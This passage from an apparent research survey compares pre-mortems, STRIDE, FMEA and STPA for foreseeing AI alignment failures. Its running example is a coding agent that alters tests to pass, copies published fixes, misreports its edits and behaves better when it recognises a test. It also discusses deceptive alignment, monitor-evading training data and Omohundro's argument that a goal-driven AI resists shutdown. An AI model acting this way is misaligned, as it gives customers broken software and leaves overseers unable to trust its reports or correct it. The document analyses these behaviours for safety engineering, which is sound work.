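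Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to consider accidents as well as attacks. Its main examples are user mistakes, such as trusting a wrong answer. It also tells teams to decide which actions a system should never take, which is more useful for alignment. "The agent must never change an existing test" would be a good rule of this kind, because it applies even when there is no attacker and engineers can check whether the agent obeys it.

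A team can also adapt STRIDE by treating the agent as a possible attacker. Scandariato and colleagues' definition of threat modelling already covers malicious insiders, and the analysis works even if the agent has no malice. The entries in each category then change: under tampering, the agent rewrites the tests; under information disclosure, it looks up the published fix it was not supposed to see; and under repudiation, it reports that it left the tests alone. If the team also diagrams the training set-up, with an arrow for the reward, it can look for reward hacking before training starts.

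Goal misgeneralisation is harder to find this way. An agent that "repairs" correct code because it has learned to keep making changes may be authorised to edit that code. Its edits would then cross no security boundary, so even a team that treats the agent as an attacker has little reason to list this behaviour.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In FMEA, a team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and records how each could fail. The method has a long history in the aerospace and car industries. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives a typical procedure:

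1. List what the system has to do and break this down into detailed functions.
2. For each part or function, list the failure modes, meaning the ways it could fail to do its job.
3. Find the causes of each failure mode.
4. Work out the effects, both on the part itself and on the whole system.
5. Score each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability, and multiply the scores.
6. Propose actions to reduce the risk.

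The scores usually run from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the failure is. Detectability is easy to read backwards, because a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product is the risk priority number (RPN), which teams use to decide what to work on first:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

One row for the coding agent could look like this:

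| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Repair the reported bug |
| Failure mode | The agent alters tests so that they pass |
| Cause | In training, the reward depended only on whether the tests passed |
| Effect | The customer releases software that still has the bug |
| Severity | 8 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detectability | 9 |
| RPN | 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 |
| Action | Restore the original tests before running them |

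Suppose another row, "The agent writes a password into its log", scores 7 × 5 × 6 = 210. The team will then work on altered tests first. An engineer objects that altered tests are easier to detect than the team had assumed. When the team ran the agent on several hundred practice tasks, reviewers easily spotted the few cases in which it changed a test. The team lowers the detectability score from 9 to 5. The RPN for altered tests falls to 8 × 4 × 5 = 160, and the password problem now ranks higher.

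The engineer's argument is sound only if the agent behaves in practice tasks as it does in customers' projects. If it recognises that it is being tested and leaves the tests alone, or alters only those that reviewers would easily notice, the trials are misleading. The ranking then depends on a number that the team cannot know. The team may also lower the occurrence score from 4 to 2 because of the trials, which would reduce the RPN to 80. Such a difference in behaviour is realistic, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in peralice's experiment when a line of text identified the task as part of a benchmark.

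The team can reduce this problem by automatically comparing the test files before and after each repair, in customers' projects as well as in trials. This would make the lower detectability score easier to defend. But the comparison would miss code that works only for the test inputs, because the agent can write such code without changing a test file.

### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

Even when the scores are right, multiplying them to get the RPN is mathematically flawed. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the three scales are ordinal, which means the numbers rank the levels but do not measure how far apart they are. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 4, although the scale only establishes that it is worse.

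A minor failure that is common and hard to notice, such as the agent writing slightly slower code than it should, might score 2 × 9 × 9 = 162, just ahead of altered tests at 160. If the severity level for altered tests were labelled 8.5 instead of 8, all ten levels would stay in the same order, so the scale would contain the same information. But altered tests would then score 8.5 × 4 × 5 = 170 and rank above the slower code, even though neither failure had changed.

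Shebl and colleagues also draw on work by Bowles on gaps in the RPN scale. Three scores from 1 to 10 can be combined in 1,000 ways, but they produce only 120 distinct values, so 88% of the numbers between 1 and 1,000 never occur. No RPN can be a multiple of 11, for example, and the highest value after 1,000 is 900. These gaps make it hard to say what a difference of 50 or 100 points means.

Very different risks can also have the same RPN. Twenty-four combinations of scores give 120, including a rare disaster (10 × 2 × 6) and a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 6). A team that acts on everything above a set threshold has to treat these two alike.

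The effect of a small scoring error depends on the other scores. If a failure scores 3 × 8 × 8 = 192, raising severity by one point adds 64. If it scores 8 × 3 × 8 = 192, the same change adds only 24. In the original row for altered tests, raising detectability by one point would add 32, but raising occurrence by one point would add 72. The result is most sensitive to the occurrence score, which a model that recognises tests can also distort.

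These objections apply to the ranking, and the rows can be useful without it. Shebl and colleagues, who studied FMEA in hospitals, still consider it a good way for people from different professions to map a process together, but they advise hospitals not to rely on it alone to set priorities.

Microsoft recommends ranking risks by impact rather than by impact multiplied by likelihood. It warns that multiplying the two gives false comfort when a system has a huge number of users, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Likelihood is instead used to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. Ranking by impact also helps with alignment failures, because a model's good behaviour in tests can make a failure look rare or easy to catch without making its consequences look less serious.

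*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) replaces detectability with exposure and multiplies it by severity and probability. This makes sense for ranking failures that monitoring has already found, but a team using FMEA before release still has to consider failures it might not notice.

### Can an FMEA include alignment failures?

The row about altered tests shows that it can, but only if someone writes it. Several published versions prompt teams to write such rows. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that covers data, models, tools, people, attacks and governance, and adds failures of planning and action for agents. Its model failures include shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that happens to work instead of learning the intended task. An engineer who reads that entry may well think of copied fixes.

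*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses deceptive alignment as an example, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The component is the training method meant to align the model, the failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, since the deception is by definition not obvious.

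They could write this row because they treated the training method as a component. A team that lists only the parts of the finished product, such as the model, the command line and the log, has no obvious place for the row. Even if the training method is on the list, someone has to know that training can go wrong in this way. Working through a list of parts helps people remember failures they already know about more than it helps them discover new ones.

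Looking for broken parts can also miss failures in which every part works. When the coding agent passes by copying a fix, the test program runs correctly, the training script assigns the reward exactly as written, and the agent does what earned rewards before. An analyst who inspects each part separately could conclude that all three are working. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) makes the same distinction between FMEA, which deals with broken components, and STPA, which deals with unsafe interactions and inadequate control.

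### Systems-theoretic process analysis

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to explain why interactions matter. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. Those sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. Although no part had broken, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

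An STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts define its purpose. They ask what matters to the people involved and list the losses that those people would find unacceptable. For each loss they identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to it, and then turn each hazard around to get a safety constraint. For the coding agent, this could give:

- Loss: a customer's software fails in use.
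- Hazard: the project contains a bug that its records show as repaired.
- Constraint: the records must not show a bug as repaired unless the repair works.

The wording of the hazard includes no cause, so it covers an honest mistake, a copied fix that does not suit the customer's version, and a test that the agent has altered. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving the cause out because naming one too early makes people overlook others.

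In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, which is a diagram of controllers and the things they control. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. For the coding agent, the developers control the agent through training and can withdraw it from use. The customer's programmer gives it tasks and approves or rejects its changes. The agent controls the project by editing files. The feedback consists of test results, the agent's own reports and records of use.

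A downward arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command. Leveson and Thomas stress that the arrow does not imply obedience, so STPA analysts do not assume that the agent follows its instructions. They also consider each controller's process model, which is what it believes about the thing it controls. For example, the programmer may believe that the agent has left the tests unchanged.

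In the third step, analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe: it is missing, someone gives it when they should not, its timing or order is wrong, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The last applies only to commands that continue over time. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, arranges the results in a table with one column for each way. Here the columns are three of the commands in the coding agent's control structure:

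| Way to be unsafe | The agent edits the project | The programmer approves changes | Training rewards the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent makes no edit although the bug is real. | The programmer leaves an urgent, correct repair waiting. | A correct repair earns nothing because a test is faulty. |
| Wrongly given | The agent edits correct code after someone reports a bug that does not exist. | The programmer approves a repair although the agent altered the tests. | The agent earns a reward for copying a published fix. |
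| Mistimed | The agent starts editing before it has read the whole bug report. | The programmer approves a change before checking which files it affects. | The agent receives its reward before a check for cheating has finished. |
| Wrong duration | The agent goes on editing after it has repaired the bug. | The programmer leaves automatic approval on after a trial ends. | Developers continue training with the same tests after the agent has learned to game them. |

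The entry about a nonexistent bug is the example of goal misgeneralisation that neither ATE nor VSD produced. The analyst found it by asking when editing code would be the wrong thing to do, without having to guess what goal the agent had learned. The entry leads directly to a test in which the agent is given a false bug report to see whether it leaves the code alone.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four ways are provably complete, but an analysis can still be incomplete because each entry also needs a context in which the command is unsafe, and people have to think of the contexts themselves. An analyst could easily write "The agent edits a file that belongs to another team" under "wrongly given" and not look for other contexts in which an edit would be unsafe.

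In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe command could occur and how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect. For example, when the agent has altered the tests, the programmer may still approve the repair because the screen shows that all the tests passed. This feedback is accurate, but it misleads the programmer into believing that the repair works. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aviation, in which the measured speed of a locked wheel is correctly zero while the aircraft is still moving.

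The solution is to give the programmer better feedback. The version control system could list every test file that changed. The agent's own report isn't enough, because the agent is what the programmer is trying to check. A team could arrive at this requirement without deciding whether the agent is likely to cheat, or why it would.

Analysts can examine the release decision in the same way. The developers are the controllers, releasing the agent is the command, and the results of their tests are the feedback. STPA gives the analysts a reason to ask how test results could be accurate and still mislead the developers. A participant may then think of evaluation awareness, but only if they already know that models can recognise tests.

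STPA works less well when the controller is a learned model. Part of the fourth step is asking whether the controller's rules for choosing commands are faulty. Engineers can read the rules in an aircraft's braking software. In the coding agent, any such rules are spread across a neural network's learned numbers, so the team mostly has to guess whether they are faulty. STPA is therefore better at showing where misbehaviour would go unnoticed than at predicting which misbehaviour training will produce.

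Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) point out in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that it is also laborious, and that developers often lack the training to do it well. They have adapted the method to AI products, as have Doshi and colleagues.

### What each input can reveal

The methods differ most in what a team has to put into them:

| Method | Input | Failures that it reveals most easily | What the team must add to find altered tests |
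|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | A plan and the participants' experience | Problems that someone already suspects | A participant who has seen training runs |
| STRIDE | A data flow diagram | Ways for an attacker to get in | The agent as a possible attacker |
| FMEA | A list of parts or steps | Parts that fail to do their job | The training reward as a part |
| STPA | A control structure | Commands that are wrong in context, and poor feedback | The tests as feedback that could mislead |

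The additions in the last column are small and require no new method, but a team is unlikely to make them unless it already has some idea that a model can game its tests. STPA depends least on this idea, because its analysts routinely examine whether feedback is missing or misleading. STRIDE probably depends on it most, since its users normally look for human attackers.

The methods also differ in how precise their entries are. A pre-mortem may produce only "The agent cheated", which names a failure without enough detail to test for it. An STPA entry has to include the controller, the command and the context, so engineers can often turn it into a test with little further work. A team with time for both could hold the pre-mortem first, because it takes only an hour, and then use STPA to work out when and how each suspected failure could happen.

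When a team can start each method also depends on the input it needs. A team can hold a pre-mortem as soon as it has a plan. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA before the main design decisions, with a rough control structure that the team makes more detailed later. STRIDE needs at least a first sketch of the software's architecture. For the coding agent, all three are most useful before reinforcement learning begins, when the team can still change the reward without retraining the agent.

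## Arguments about whether failures of learned systems can be foreseen

A team that meets before reinforcement learning begins can still change the reward easily, but it has no trained agent to observe. If it waits until the agent is trained, it can observe the agent's behavior, but changing the reward then means training again. The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in a 1980 book, and people have argued since then about whether foresight can solve it.

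### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's point was that people can control a technology most easily when they know least about its harms, and that by the time they know the harms, "control has become costly and slow", in the wording that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets it out as a formal argument:

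1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails because the technology has become rigid.
4. So attempts at control fail.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could anticipate air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, so much depended on cars that change was difficult.

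*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options for governments: keep regulation flexible enough to adapt, or predict possible futures as early as possible. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and favored flexibility. On this view, developers should prefer "corrigible" decisions, those whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct at little expense. For the coding agent, this might mean releasing it to a few customers first, logging its commands and keeping the old version ready.

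Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that a team can't decide how much to spend on it without predicting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for monitoring air quality. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the coding agent, because a team can't decide what to log without some idea of what the agent might do wrong. Monitoring therefore reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it.

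Croy argues that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Croy doubts that the electric car of 1990 was new in the way that the car of 1908 had been, since people could forecast the electric car's effects much better. Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge's own work, which suggests that knowing about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even if little is known about the technology at hand. A coding agent in 2026 resembles the electric car because developers have already published what earlier agents did when they were rewarded for passing tests.

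Machine learning developers can also run a model thousands of times before any customer does, whereas a carmaker in 1908 could not test how a million cars would affect the air. Such testing helps more with foreseeing a model's behaviour than its effects on society. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which finds the dilemma especially apparent in AI, focuses on sociotechnical risks that are hard to forecast until a system is in use at scale. By contrast, an agent that cheats on tests may do so early in trials, unless it recognises that it is being tried out.

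### Failures that researchers named in advance

Researchers described several alignment failures before they were common in deployed systems, which is the best evidence that deliberation can foresee such failures. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a March 2008 talk, starts with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. A sufficiently capable robot will try to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. It will also try to acquire computing power and energy, which would help it win, and to protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if the goal changed. Omohundro holds that this reasoning applies whatever the goal and however engineers build the system.

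Omohundro also clearly described reward hacking in the talk. If the robot's designers tell it to maximize an internal count of its wins, it can increase the count without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* why that advice is hard to follow. An agent usually perceives only part of the world. Some physical device has to compute its reward, and the agent may be able to tamper with that device. Thorough checking is also too much work to do every time, so designers use substitutes that take less work, such as the set of tests for the coding agent.

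Amodei and colleagues named five problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: its designers cannot afford to check its work thoroughly very often.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
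- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Some of the details anticipated later problems. One of the easily measured substitutes is whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, which is close to the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI later suspected of contributing to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Another passage proposes "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal an agent trying to cheat, and warns that a capable agent might see through them and misbehave elsewhere. This describes the problem of evaluation awareness, at a time when no language model could hold a conversation for long. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) treats sycophancy and reward hacking as familiar problems. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) states that misalignment had long been a theoretical possibility, and that the new development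 is that harmful strategic behaviour has been seen in actual models.

It is less clear how much this record proves. Amodei and colleagues already knew of an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer, and of game-playing agents that won by exploiting glitches. Their contribution was to argue that such failures had general causes and were not just individual designers' mistakes. They were also specialists writing a research paper, whereas a product team may have only an afternoon to anticipate failures.

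There is also a selection problem, because people remember the warnings that came true. Nobody can calculate what share of alignment researchers' predictions came true without a full list of them. The predictions also didn't fully cover the failures that occurred. For example, distributional shift only loosely covers goal misgeneralisation.

### Why a search of the design can miss learned behaviour

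The opposing argument starts from the fact that the designers of a learned system write a training procedure, which produces the rules that govern the system's behaviour. Many different rules can fit the same training record. For the coin-collecting agent, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so a reviewer could have studied the code and every training level without learning which goal the agent had adopted.

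Emergent misalignment is even harder to foresee. Training a model on data with one narrow flaw, such as bad advice in a single field, sometimes makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. A reviewer who reads the data may predict that the model will give bad advice in that field, but has little reason to predict deception elsewhere.

This argument is sound, but it does not show that deliberation is useless. A design constrains behaviour even when it does not fully determine it. Anyone who reads that the coding agent's reward depends only on passing tests can infer that the agent will be rewarded for passing them by any means, honest or not. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to foresee, because endless unintended goals would have earned the same reward. With emergent misalignment, a team has hardly anything in the documents to reason from. Teams can therefore foresee some alignment failures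 much better than others, and reward hacking is probably the easiest to foresee.

### Class, instance, rate and trigger

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what someone is supposed to foresee. For the coding agent, there are at least four possibilities:

| What the team foresees | Example |
|---|---|
| The class of failure | The agent will find ways to pass the tests without repairing the bug. |
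| The instance | It will copy the published fix from the project's history. |
| The rate | It will look for the fix in about 4% of runs. |
| The trigger | It will do so mainly when the bug report is too vague to work from. |

Reasoning about incentives is good at identifying classes of failure, but less good at predicting specific failures. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that designers can penalise a robot for breaking a particular vase but may be unable to list every disruptive thing it could do. A team that knows only that an agent may game its tests can still restore the original tests before every run and read the command logs. But it can't rate how likely each failure is, as a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) requires. It may also guard against the wrong failure, for example by blocking the agent's access to the project's history while the agent learns to write code that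 works only for the test inputs.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this distinction in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each kind, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training, each with one misaligned option. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged if a model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would produce.

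The forecasters in this experiment were AI systems. They were told the class of failure and given its definition, a description of the model and a sample of the data. They then had to estimate the probability that the failure would emerge in that particular model after particular training. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases.

Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts using AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rated failure as more likely in a case where it emerged than in a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Without special help, seventeen of the most capable models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a set with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance.

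A purpose-built system did much better, with an AUROC of 0.80 and 69.7% of the balanced cases classified correctly. One AI agent searches the dataset for harmful patterns and writes a report, and a model then rates how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A statistical formula combines these ratings with the failure's frequency in earlier training runs and the model's behaviour before training. The formula relied almost entirely on how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind, which suggests that it was better at recognising a corrupting dataset than at predicting which failure would follow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which on its own had lacked a careful reading of the data and a record of past runs, ranked the cases nearly as well when given the same four pieces of information, with an AUROC of 0.785.

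This is fairly strong evidence that naming a failure and predicting whether it will occur are different skills. It is only indirect evidence about engineering teams, who know their own training pipeline and can discuss it. Ten of the datasets also contained examples that Chen and colleagues had selected to evade a safety monitor, which makes them harder to judge by reading. The experiment covered only supervised training on 1,000 examples at a time, whereas the coding agent would learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet run the same test there.

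### Scepticism about forecasting

Some critics doubt the forecasting methods themselves. *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, an unsigned blog post, argues that the worst ethical problems in technology come from unintended consequences that nobody knows about in advance. Analysts must first guess these consequences and then their effects. If the two guesses were independent and each had an even chance of being right, the whole forecast would be right only a quarter of the time. The post also asserts that scenario methods have a bad record and do no better than chance, and criticizes Brey for never evaluating any of them.

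The post gives no data for the claim about chance, so there is little reason to accept it. The complaint about Brey is fairer. In the 2012 paper, Brey argues that only methodologically sound forecasting can overcome uncertainty about the future, but does not show that any particular method is sound. In the 2017 chapter, Brey concedes that foresight studies have often been "completely off", but replies that they tend to be more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. They can also show what a development depends on, even when they fail to predict it. Brey adds that most analysts now claim only to describe plausible or possible futures. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, likewise defends anticipation as a necessary heuristic that aids critical thinking.

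It is reasonable to claim only that a future is plausible, but an analyst who does so can hardly be wrong, and so cannot build the track record that the sceptics want.

Brey also describes a rival approach that depends less on prediction. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a technology as a social experiment and asks whether that experiment is acceptable. Under this approach, developers should introduce the technology in small steps, contain its hazards as far as they reasonably can and inform the people involved. This suits learned systems well, but Croy's objection still applies, because nobody can contain a hazard without some idea of what it is.

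Sceptics point to the poor record of social forecasting, but for the coding agent this record counts more heavily against predictions of some application harms than against predictions of the more testable alignment failures. Long-range scenarios deal with markets, habits and laws over decades. A team that writes "the agent may copy published fixes" can test this by running the agent next week, and a wrong guess wastes an hour or two. "Junior programmers will lose the chance to learn" is a much easier idea to think of, but nobody can check it before release.

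### Lazar's case for conditional forecasts

*Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), accepts many of these criticisms but still defends anticipation. Lazar mainly criticises technological determinism, here the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. That belief ignores the institutions that the technology enters and the ways people repurpose it. Early critics of the internet, for example, saw that recommendation algorithms could trap people in filter bubbles and concluded that they would. Lazar finds the same mistake in much of the theory of existential risk from AI. Omohundro's chess robot example seems open to this criticism, because Omohundro infers the robot's behaviour from its having a goal, without mentioning how it was built or who is supervising it.

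Lazar proposes that analysts assume a capability that today's systems could plausibly acquire, hold social institutions roughly fixed, and ask which features of the system would make good or bad outcomes more likely. This is more modest than prediction, because analysts do not need to forecast whether the capability will arrive or how everything will turn out. Lazar calls the range of futures that people can study in this way the "technological horizon". For example, AI agents in an economy dominated by large platform companies would probably concentrate power further. Designers can work against that hazard while the eventual outcome remains open.

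Lazar argues that the effort is most worthwhile when progress is fast, research reaches users quickly, outcomes could vary widely, and people have some influence over them. AI meets all four conditions, though Lazar admits that the second is contentious. A company can send a new model to huge numbers of users in a software update, which leaves little time to react.

Lazar's main example of a successful warning is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would produce biased decisions, and the actual harm has been smaller than their work might have led people to expect. Lazar credits the warnings, and may well be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than expected if the warnings had been exaggerated. The essay offers no comparison that could distinguish these explanations. Discrimination is also an application harm, so the example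 shows little about alignment failures.

The conditional form transfers well. Engineers can look up both conditions and check the result in a statement such as "If the reward depends only on the tests, and the agent can reach the published fix, it will learn to copy it." But Lazar's question starts from capabilities, and a team could list everything the coding agent can do and still not know what training has inclined it to do.

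### Learning from real failures

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, doubt that reasoning is the right place to start. They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues named and compared them with real cases.

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers already had a system for reviewing operators' behavior but rarely used it, and US investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. One hospital spent $62 million on IBM's Watson cancer adviser. Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law blocked access to patient records, and its advice was often too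 general to help. The project ended before any doctor trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that real accidents seldom result from a technical malfunction alone. They therefore argue that researchers should study errors in engineering practice, check their ideas of what can go wrong against real cases, and consult more of the people affected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) takes a similar approach by examining 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Its categories of failure include misuse, privacy leakage and inadequate oversight.

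The Uber case counts against relying too heavily on foresight. Someone had evidently anticipated an inattentive operator, since the company had a way to check for one. The failure came at the last stage, acting on that knowledge, so a longer list of risks would not have helped.

But past accidents are a poor guide to failures that have not happened yet or that nobody has noticed. An agent that copies a fix, for example, leaves a repair that looks fine, so it may not prompt an investigation as a car crash does. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem of AI systems learning to recognise tests and behave differently in them, when researchers could hardly have found a deployed system that did so. Lazar adds that some harms may arrive before anyone can develop a remedy, so waiting for cases could mean acting too late.

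Raji and Dobbe's main cases predate the current language models. Developers have since published the kind of engineering evidence Raji and Dobbe called for, much of it about reward hacking. Real cases have confirmed at least one of the classes of failure that came partly from theory, so such cases work better as a check on a team's list of possible failures than as a limit on what the list may include.

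### What each argument predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations about what studies of anticipatory methods should find:

| Argument | What the evidence should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation can reach alignment failures. | Teams name classes such as reward hacking before they test anything. | Only participants who have read about earlier cases name them. |
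| The design does not settle learned behaviour. | Exercises find far more application harms than alignment failures, and extra time with the documents helps little. | Teams that see only documents predict particular failures and their rates. |
| Forecasting is no better than chance. | A team's entries come true no more often than entries from a random list. | Entries about the next release come true much more often. |
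| Conditional forecasts work better (Lazar). | Entries that name a feature and a setting hold up better than general predictions. | Both kinds do equally well. |
| Real failures are the best guide (Raji and Dobbe). | Teams that study past incidents find more, and many released failures involve warnings that people ignored. | Most released failures are of kinds that no earlier incident resembled. |

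Researchers cannot distinguish between the first two arguments by only counting entries, because a team may name every class of failure and predict no instance. They would have to score classes and instances separately and record what each participant knew beforehand. An engineer who writes "reward hacking" after reading about it in another developer's report has made good use of the literature, but has not shown that the exercise can reveal a failure that nobody has described.

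## Measurements of how much pre-mortems and hazard analyses find

Researchers have observed people carrying out pre-mortems, threat modelling and hazard analyses. Most of this work comes from security, hospitals and management research, and very little concerns machine learning, but it is the best evidence of how much people find by thinking through a plan or a diagram. Some researchers counted the problems participants listed, others measured participants' confidence in a plan, and only a few compared the listed problems with a list of real ones, which is necessary to measure recall.

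### Pre-mortems and the 30% claim

The best-known figure about pre-mortems comes from a 2007 article in which Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He attributed this finding to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events and counted the reasons they gave. They varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had definitely happened than when they considered that it might happen. In *The premortem*, Collins compares this result with Klein's sentence. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly" in that sentence.

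Suppose the coding agent's team lists ten reasons for failure when its leader asks what might go wrong, and thirteen when the leader asks the team to imagine that the launch has already failed. The three extra reasons raise recall if they are real problems, but if they are fanciful, recall stays the same and precision falls. The 1989 result is compatible with either outcome.

Later researchers mostly measured confidence in plans. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu pandemic. Each student used one of five procedures, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions,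 confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

Less confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought. A team may needlessly delay a sound coding agent after losing confidence in it, or regain confidence after proposing solutions to the wrong problems.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, repeated the confidence result on a small scale. The plan they used was a university's demand that everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. In an experiment with 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost significantly more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In another, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure led to better idea generation, but they report only confidence and understanding of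 the plan, and leave the quality of the reasons and solutions to future studies.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff comes much closer to measuring what a pre-mortem finds. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a real case in which people had missed some potentially catastrophic risks.

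A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They counted a risk as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and also checked which teams had found the risks from the historical case. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and were better at finding the historical ones.

This is good evidence that a pre-mortem beats ordinary brainstorming, since the historical risks were real and hard to foresee. It is weaker evidence about how a pre-mortem compares with a systematic method such as STPA. The creativity score is an odd choice for a safety exercise, because a risk such as "the agent may delete a customer's files" can be plausible and serious without being creative.

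None of these experiments used a software product. Klein's story about the slow algorithm for military planners involves software, but it is a single success, and he doesn't count what the session missed.

### Students using STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues measured both precision and recall. In their main study, 41 master's students worked in ten teams on a digital publishing system for a newspaper company, which they knew from about 50 pages of documentation. The students had three lectures and a lab session, more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had received, and worked from the catalogue of threat trees. Two of the researchers, both security experts, decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and marked the teams' reports against them.

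On average, a team listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36.

The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. The best team raises the average considerably, and the median recall, calculated from each team's counts, is about 26%. All the teams had the same training and catalogue, so a manager who knows only that a team used STRIDE knows very little about how much it found.

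The teams spent about 25 person-hours each on average, but those that spent longer did not find more correct threats. This is weak evidence because there were only ten teams, but it fits the prediction that spending more hours on the same documents helps little.

The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and conversations at the final exams gave Scandariato and colleagues the same impression. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (rank correlation 0.81). The researchers suggest that awareness of the difficulty may lead to better results. Alternatively, searching more thoroughly may have shown teams how hard the task was. Under either explanation, a team's belief that it has found all the threats is poor evidence that none were missed.

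The researchers looked for threats that everyone had missed and found none. They had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the students. For denial of service, where a threat tree could have as many as 20 end points, the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found.

In a follow-up, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with access controls. Their diagrams had 47 elements, compared with 14 in the main study, and the work took about three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. Four teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that the low recall in the main study was not due to chance.

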